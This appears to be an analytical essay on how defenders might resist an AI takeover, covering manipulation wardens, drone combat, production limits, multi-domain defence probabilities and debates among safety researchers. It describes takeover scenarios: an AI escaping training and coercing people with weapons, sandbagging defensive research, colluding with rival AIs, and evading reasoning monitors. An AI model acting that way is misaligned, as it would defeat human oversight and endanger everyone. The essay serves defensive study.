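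Buterin proposes giving people a personal AI that is loyal to them and checks what other AIs tell them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 120 people, who had to make decisions such as whom to hire or which files a coding agent could read. An AI with a hidden goal got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. When a weaker AI, the "warden", read the conversation and privately advised the user, the figure fell to 30.4%. But the warden also made people warier of honest AIs, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points.

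The warden was an ordinary general model with a narrow job, so its owners could adapt it to a new kind of manipulation by changing its instructions. It also protected people even though it was weaker than the AI it watched, which supports Buterin's hope that a slightly less capable defender would be enough.

Another system labels manipulative tactics as they appear and explains what the AI may be trying to achieve. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested it on 488 people seeking advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards that goal with the labels than without them.

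The design of a warning seems to matter a lot. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared four versions of a tool that monitors conversations. Only the version that warned users at the moment of manipulation, without asking for a response, significantly reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Four in five participants never reported a manipulative message, so people can resist manipulation better without getting better at spotting it. With 150 people spread over five groups, though, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits from the other versions.

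In all these experiments, the persuader was a model following instructions and had not been trained against the defence. A persuader trained against the warden might learn to avoid whatever triggers it. People may also start to ignore warnings they see every day.

A simpler defence is to require two people to approve anything dangerous. If the AI in the warden experiment had needed to persuade two people who judged independently, its success rate would have fallen from 65% to 43%, or from 30% to 9% with a warden. Colleagues rarely judge independently, since they talk to each other and may consult the same AI, so the real benefit would be smaller. But the rule does not depend on recognising particular tactics, so a new style of argument does not make it obsolete.

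### Pilots and racing drones

Flying a combat aircraft or a racing drone requires decisions within a fraction of a second, which is too little time for an AI that first reasons in words. In August 2020, DARPA held a competition between AI programs in simulated dogfights. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It had perfect information about its opponent's position, and it used head-on gun attacks that the US Air Force forbids in training.

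Later tests used real aircraft. In 2023, AI programs flew a modified F-16 in close manoeuvres against another F-16 with a human pilot, but DARPA did not announce who won. In mid-2025, the aircraft maker Saab let a program from the defence company Helsing fly a Gripen fighter in long-range combat exercises, with a pilot on board. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

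Drone racing has produced clearer results. In 2023, a team led from the University of Zurich described Swift, a program that won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to react to sensor data, compared with about 220 for an expert. Training took less than an hour on one desktop computer, so retraining it for a new track would be quick. But the team had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, and it could fail if the surroundings looked different from its training data. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi.

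In another Delft project in 2025, Ferede and colleagues trained one neural network to fly two quite different racing drones, and other networks to fly only one of them. The shared network was slightly slower. But networks trained only on an exact simulation of a single drone failed when the team moved them to the real one. Varying the simulated drone during training made the networks more reliable but slower. Even a network meant for one drone therefore needed some flexibility to work outside the simulation.

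These results support LeCun's claim about specialised machines when the task is narrow and time is short, but an attacking AI could use the same kind of program.

### Targets, factories and losses

A program that flies well still needs somebody to choose its targets, decide how many machines to send and judge whether the attack achieved anything. These decisions usually take minutes or weeks, so a general AI agent would have time to reason about them. Data for them are also scarce, and the aims are often disputed. Defenders could leave these decisions to human commanders and use specialist programs for the flying.

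Better decisions may not make up for having too few machines. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of this during the First World War. In his model, if every machine can fire at any opposing machine, a side's fighting strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the square of their number. An attacker with 200 drones facing 1,000 would need each one to be 25 times as effective to have an even chance. Real battles often depart from this model because terrain and range limit which machines can fire at each other.

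An AI that had captured drones by hacking would also need to replace its losses by capturing more or having a factory build them. A force of 1,000 drones that loses 5% of its remaining machines each day has about 215 left after 30 days.

Even well-funded governments expand weapons production slowly. The United States made about 14,000 standard artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Three years later it made about 40,000, although the army wanted 100,000. Small drones are easier to build, and Ukraine's output grew from very little in 2022 to about two million in 2024. But Ukrainian manufacturers relied heavily on Chinese parts, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which most drone motors need.

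AI could help a factory produce more by improving its designs and schedules or finding new suppliers. It could also pay or deceive people into doing work it could not do itself. But somebody would still have to mine the materials, deliver them and supply electricity, and defenders could disrupt each step by refusing to cooperate or switching off equipment.

This limit protects people only while they control the factories. In *AI 2027*, corporate and political leaders come to trust the AI, which then spends months building factories and solar farms before it attacks. By then, the AI would hold any advantage in production. Defenders therefore have reason to keep some production under separate human control, even if an AI could run all of it more cheaply.

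### Which defences last

The three domains differ in what an opponent can change, and in how long defenders need to respond.

| Domain | Defences likely to last | Defences likely to age | Where evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Filters and masks | DNA-order screening | Whether cleaner air can stop an outbreak across a whole city |
| Persuasion | Approval by two people | Warnings and tools that detect manipulation | Persuaders trained against the defence, or asking for dangerous acts |
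| Physical force | Control of factories and materials | Drone programs and jammers | General AI directing a long campaign |

Lasting biological defences are expensive to install and take years to prepare, so defenders who start after an attack begins will depend mostly on screening, testing and masks they have already stored. Defences against persuasion can change quickly, and researchers tested the warden less than a year after the large British study appeared. Getting people to use such tools is difficult, although Buterin argues that protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers may be enough in a short crisis.

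Retooling times vary most for physical force. A team can train a new racing program in an hour, and both armies in Ukraine have changed their drones within weeks, but a new ammunition factory can take years. An AI that planned better than its opponents would still have to win with the machines that existed when the fighting began, unless it could prolong the fighting enough to build more.

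## From single domains to the whole conflict

Defenders could hold most domains with good specialist systems and still lose the conflict. The outcome depends on how many domains an attacker has to win and how easily each side can move resources between them. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, the 2025 essay that describes the many-to-one problem, states the pessimistic view as a "single domain theorem": if an attacker beats the defenders in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, it has beaten the whole defence.

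### Is any one domain enough?

The theorem is true by definition, because a domain counts as sufficient only if winning it brings control. It is still a useful reminder that strength in one area, such as air filtration, can't make up for losing the war. But it doesn't settle the main dispute, which is whether any sufficient domain exists.

The essay describes a hypothetical AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire it again unless people obey. The AI would have to succeed at persuasion, physical force and probably computer security, so defenders could stop it by defeating it in any one of these domains.

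The essay also suggests that an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough. But such a weapon could kill most people without giving the AI control of anything. The AI would still need robots or surviving people to provide electricity, repairs and new chips. In *AI 2027*, the AI has its factories before it attacks, so it has already won a large part of the economy.

Physical force is a better candidate, since an AI that could defeat every army could probably make people obey it. Kokotajlo used this point against Buterin's proposals for defending each country locally. He accepted that local defences might prevent a single decisive strike. But he argued that even if France's power grid and networks withstood a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies. The AI in his scenario commands that army because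 governments trust it, so its military victory depends on having first persuaded them.

Persuasion may be the domain that comes closest to being enough to win the whole conflict. If an AI persuaded the leaders of a powerful country to give it control of the army and the factories, it might never have to defeat the other defences.

### Five defences

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many domains it must win. Suppose there are five independent defences, each with a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is only 77%, so an attacker who needs a single breach succeeds 23% of the time. An attacker who must breach three of the five succeeds about 0.1% of the time.

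Those figures assume the failures are independent, which is unlikely when the same AI attacks everywhere. An AI that can defeat one defence is more likely to be able to defeat the next. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker is fairly weak and each defence fails 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is much stronger and each defence fails 41% of the time. Each defence still holds 95% of the time on average, but the chances of a takeover change.

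| Defences the attacker must break | Success if failures are independent | Success if they depend on the attacker's ability |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | 14% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 3.3% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 0.12% |

If the attacker needs only one breach, the link between failures helps the defenders, because failures that tend to happen together leave more occasions with none. If the attacker needs three, the link makes a takeover nearly 30 times as likely. Shared weaknesses are therefore most worrying for people who take reassurance from having several layers of defence.

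Ability is only one of the connections between domains. An attacker who breaks into a hospital's computers may learn which of its staff to deceive, and one who deceives a manager may get the air filters switched off. The defences may also share a weakness if the same AI model helped design them all. And a general AI agent can apply what it learns in one domain to the others, while the specialists defending those domains may never communicate with each other.

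### Moving resources between domains

An attacker who can choose where to strike does even better than these probabilities suggest. The units in the following example are illustrative and do not measure any real AI or army.

In a simple example, an attacker has 100 units of resources to divide among five domains as it chooses. The defenders have 150 units, fixed at 30 in each domain. The side with more units in a domain wins it, and the defenders win ties. Although the defenders have 50% more units overall, the attacker can win any domain by putting 31 units there. It can win three domains with 93 of its 100 units, so requiring three breaches for a takeover doesn't protect the defenders here, although it made a takeover very unlikely when failures were independent.

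The defenders can fix this by making some of their resources transferable. If 87.5 of their units can move between domains, the other 62.5 provide 12.5 in each domain. When the attacker sends all 100 units to one domain, the defenders send the 87.5 there and match it exactly. The same reserve is enough if the attacker splits its forces, as long as the defenders see where those forces have gone and respond in time.

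The defenders can also keep every unit fixed in its domain and build better specialist systems. With 30 units in each domain, each unit would have to be worth at least 3.33 of the attacker's. A smaller advantage would still reduce the reserve they need.

| Value of a fixed specialist unit | Transferable units needed, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 3.33 | 0 |

An advantage of 3.33 is modest compared with what specialised chips can achieve, but specialists would need it in every domain and would keep it only until the attacker changed the task. The required advantage also grows with the number of domains. If the attacker found ways to fight in ten domains instead of five, the defenders would have only 15 fixed units in each, and each unit would have to be worth 6.67 of the attacker's. A defence that relied on transferable units would need 94.4 of them, only slightly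 more than before. General capacity is therefore much better protection against an attack in a domain nobody had thought of.

The difficult part for the defenders is moving units in time. Even if they have made all 150 units transferable, they lose if fewer than two-thirds of those units reach the right domain before the attacker wins it. If the attacker's resources move faster than the defenders', it could also threaten one domain to draw the reserve there and then switch to another.

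Computers running general AI are probably the easiest resource for either side to move between domains, but defenders would have to take many of them from ordinary work, and a hospital or a bank may not be able to spare them. Filters, stored masks and ammunition factories are useful in only one domain. A sensible defence would use specialist systems where the task is stable or the response has to be immediate, and keep general AI and spare computing power for everything else.

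### Colonel Blotto

Game theorists study a similar problem in the Colonel Blotto game, which goes back to a 1921 paper by the mathematician Émile Borel. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. A predictable division is usually a mistake, because an opponent who expects it can leave some battlefields nearly empty and win the rest by small margins. Good players therefore vary their choices at random.

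The economist Brian Roberson solved a general version in 2006, in which each side tries to win as many battlefields as possible. In his solution, a side with 100 troops against 150 wins an average of 1.67 of five battlefields. That is fewer than the three it would need for a majority, but a good result for an attacker who needs to win only one domain.

Defenders in the allocation example are worse off than Blotto's commanders because the attacker can see where their units are. Hiding the units would help a little, but much less than being able to move them. If the attacker put all 100 units into a domain chosen at random, the defenders could have matched that force in at most one of the five domains, so the attacker would still win at least 80% of the time.

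### When both sides have general AI

In these examples, the attacker is more flexible than the defenders. It would lose that advantage if the defenders had equally good general AI and the same specialist tools. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what would happen in that case in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world in which AI with goals of its own controlled 1% of resources and people controlled the other 99%.

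He took the name from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses. An extra mark on the board never hurts a player, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If the AI buys data centres, for example, people can have their own AI buy data centres too. Suppose humanity split into 99 groups, each with the same resources and skill as the AI. Nothing would give the AI an edge over any one group, so all 100 should finish with equal shares of influence, and people would keep 99% of the total.

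He does not think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI without learning to give it the goals they want. They would then have no safe way to copy the strategy of building a more capable AI.

Several of the others matter for a takeover. People are physically fragile, so an AI could threaten them with a plague that would not affect it, though an AI that depended on complicated machinery would have its own weakness. An AI could also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The majority can't copy that threat, because it has far more to lose. People also want to spend most of their resources on living their lives. If they put a tenth of what they had into influencing the future while the AI used everything it had, the AI's share of influence would rise from 1% to about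 9%.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the essay, objected that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that followed their wishes too closely would repeat their mistakes, while an unaligned AI would be free to exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he imagined people telling their AI to acquire resources and leave them in control of the results, rather than telling it to start a car company. This avoids the delay of explaining every decision, but people would have to trust the AI with most of its strategy.

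Copying is also the wrong response to some attacks. If an AI releases a disease, the defenders gain nothing by releasing another. Christiano allows for this, and notes that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm. Stopping a minority is easier for a majority of 99% than for one that has already lost control of much of its computing power. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was unsure how the world would reach Christiano's starting point. He worried mainly about cases in which nobody had solved alignment, where he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources.

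If defenders have general AI they can trust, the attacker's generality is no advantage in itself, and timing and willingness to take risks matter more.

### How much a lead matters

Equal access may come too late. In his July 2025 reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. The more advanced AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations.

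Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even while AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, and if at least one of them built an AI that shared human goals. He considered that unlikely, because he expected the extra work of making an AI safe to put a careful company more than three months behind.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, replied that a six-month delay "seems fine" because building physical infrastructure and taking over would take several years. He thought Buterin's arguments should make people happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment. He also saw them as a reason to oppose merging all advanced AI development into a single project, since a merger would leave no other project to catch up.

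Both estimates depend on how much changes in six months. According to METR's recent figures, the length of task an AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an AI six months ahead could finish tasks about three times as long, and one three months ahead could finish tasks 1.8 times as long. If faster AI research cut the doubling time to one month, those multiples would rise to 64 and eight. The calculation shows why a lead that seems tolerable now could be decisive during very rapid progress, although task length is not a measure of power.

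The same delay also matters more in some domains than in others. Six months is short compared with the time needed to build an ammunition factory, so Davidson's argument is strong for a conflict that depends on industrial production. It is much weaker for cyber security. On AISI's hardest simulated network, one model broke in on every attempt after its predecessor had failed every time. An attacker with a six-month lead might use it to steal the defenders' model, read their plans or gain officials' trust, and could then direct the slow work of building factories.

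Kokotajlo's argument has a weakness too. An AI that expected a safer rival to catch up within six months might have to act before it had factories or an army, without knowing it could win.

### Defences built by the AI they are meant to stop

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic problem. By the time of the takeover in *AI 2027*, people would rely on AI to design their defensive technology, and all the best AIs would belong to the same coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a defence that would prevent the takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

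Demski doubted that more companies would solve this. Even if there were hundreds, they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and the AIs might have similar faults. In the five-defence example, similar faults could also make the defences fail together.

Davidson thought sabotage would be risky for the AI. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and get human experts to make a separate list. If the experts found a good idea that the AI had missed, the developers would have some evidence that it was holding back, and they could train it to stop. He admitted that a company was unlikely to make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much doing so would help.

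Kokotajlo replied with a comparison to OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best things the company could do to avoid gaining too much unaccountable power, he expected that it would be doing few or none of them, yet people would not agree that this proved bad intentions. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Some employees might become suspicious, but they would struggle to convince the rest.

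Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that the result would depend on who applied the pressure. A few charities might achieve little, but the US government and most of civil society together could change what OpenAI did. If everybody at an AI company wanted the defences and checked the AI's work, they would have similar influence over the AI. Kokotajlo accepted this, as he had been picturing a company where the leaders trusted their AI and only a few junior employees were worried.

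The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the people in charge would be suspicious early enough. Trust matters less for defences people can test for themselves, such as air filters and mathematical proofs. Davidson's lists address the harder problem of noticing a defence the AI never proposed.

Developers already treat this kind of sabotage as a possible threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, includes a separate claim about "diffuse sandbagging", in which an AI deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Anthropic thinks its precautions would likely prevent catastrophic harm from sandbagging if the AI's bad behaviour were known or appeared only in certain situations. If bad goals were hidden and affected everything the AI did, it considers its precautions only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, and it relies largely on the separate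 judgement that such an AI is very unlikely to exist.

### Would rival AIs help each other?

Finnveden thought that superintelligent AIs with bad and conflicting goals would be more likely to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained than to keep each other in check, as defenders might hope.

GideonF, another commenter, disagreed, arguing that if three AIs were going to share the future equally, one of them might prefer to help people defeat the other two in return for 80%. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check that the AI was keeping it, so the AI could betray them once it no longer needed them. Any tool it gave them for checking might be deliberately faulty.

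Davidson thought people would have some advantages in making deals. They could use courts and contracts, while AIs planning to break the law would have less reason to trust each other's promises, and any one of them could reveal the plot. People might not have to offer much if an AI cared a great deal about its first few resources and much less about the rest.

Finnveden agreed that people should try to make such offers, but he thought the chance that they would make a good enough one was below 50%, even if it would prevent a takeover. He also expected the AIs to arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power afterwards, so that none had to rely on promises.

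Nobody has evidence about bargains between superintelligent AIs, so these arguments can't settle how likely cooperation is. They do show why adding AI systems to a defence may not add much protection, since an AI guard from another company is a separate obstacle only if it would refuse to join the attacker.

### What the law allows

Even an AI that works entirely for the defenders would have to follow rules that its opponent could ignore. According to the essay that introduced the single domain theorem, a defensive AI's owners are legally responsible for what it does. An attacker could spread to any server it hacked, or pay people with stolen money, while a defender who did the same could end up in court.

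Defenders face a particular difficulty when a hostile program is on somebody else's computer. They can remove it if the owner agrees, but otherwise only the police or another public authority might have the power to act, and that power usually stops at the border. If the AI had gained its influence entirely by lawful means, such as running successful companies, there might be no legal grounds to stop it.

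Courts can approve even unusual operations fairly quickly when the threat is clear. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Six weeks later, the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had obtained a court's permission to remove the attackers' hidden access from hundreds of American computers without first asking their owners. The FBI did not repair the flaws or search for other malicious programs, and the permission did not extend abroad. But an AI could move to new machines many times in six weeks.

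The law also gives defenders resources an attacker would find hard to get. They can raise taxes, hire experts openly, broadcast warnings that people have some reason to believe, ask other governments for help, and order a power company to disconnect a building. In the allocation example, legal authority gives the defenders more units but makes those units slower to move. Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which emergency powers apply, who may use them and when they expire.

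Byrnes doubted whether good AIs could stop bad ones, partly because of these limits. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and he expected people to keep their AIs within the law and within what the public would accept. Preventing every dangerous AI might require measures that few people would authorise before a disaster, such as intrusive control over other people's computers.

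Relaxing the rules also creates risks. A government that allowed its AI to enter any computer would have a powerful tool for spying on its citizens, and the AI could misuse that permission itself if it were misaligned.

### Building stronger AI for defence

If a lag of a few months could be fatal, defenders have a reason to develop better AI quickly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He wanted powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, protect against rogue agents in real time and invent new defences.

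Pachocki also warned against using defence as "an excuse for recklessness". He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, and called on governments to make international coordination a top priority. Pachocki works for a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in arguing for building more of it, but not for slowing down.

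Some of the three defensive jobs Pachocki lists depend more than others on having a smarter model. Securing infrastructure can begin with existing models, and he says there is a narrow window in which to use the best of them to protect critical systems. That is a reason to give defenders access to today's AI and the staff to act on what it finds. To stop a rogue agent in real time, defenders would have to keep their models up to date with the attackers', because a model that was good enough last year may fail against a newer attacker.

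Training a smarter model for that purpose could also create the attacker. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is losing some of its ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. If a company can't tell whether its new model is trustworthy, putting that model in charge of defence brings back Demski's problem. Slower development would give people more time to test the model and install defences that don't depend on it, provided less careful developers also slowed down.

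### Why the risk is low for now

Current AI systems do not seem capable of winning the kind of conflict described here. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR examined this rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

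The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, based on examples missing from the public version.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the rating. If good defences were keeping the risk low, it might stay low as AI improved, at least until an AI learned to get past them. Limited capability doesn't offer the same protection, because developers are working as fast as they can to remove the limits.

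AI may also be starting to speed up that work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that automates AI research, this time with access to much more of Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Faster AI research would make a lead of a few months more valuable, while defenders would still need years to fit air filters or build factories.
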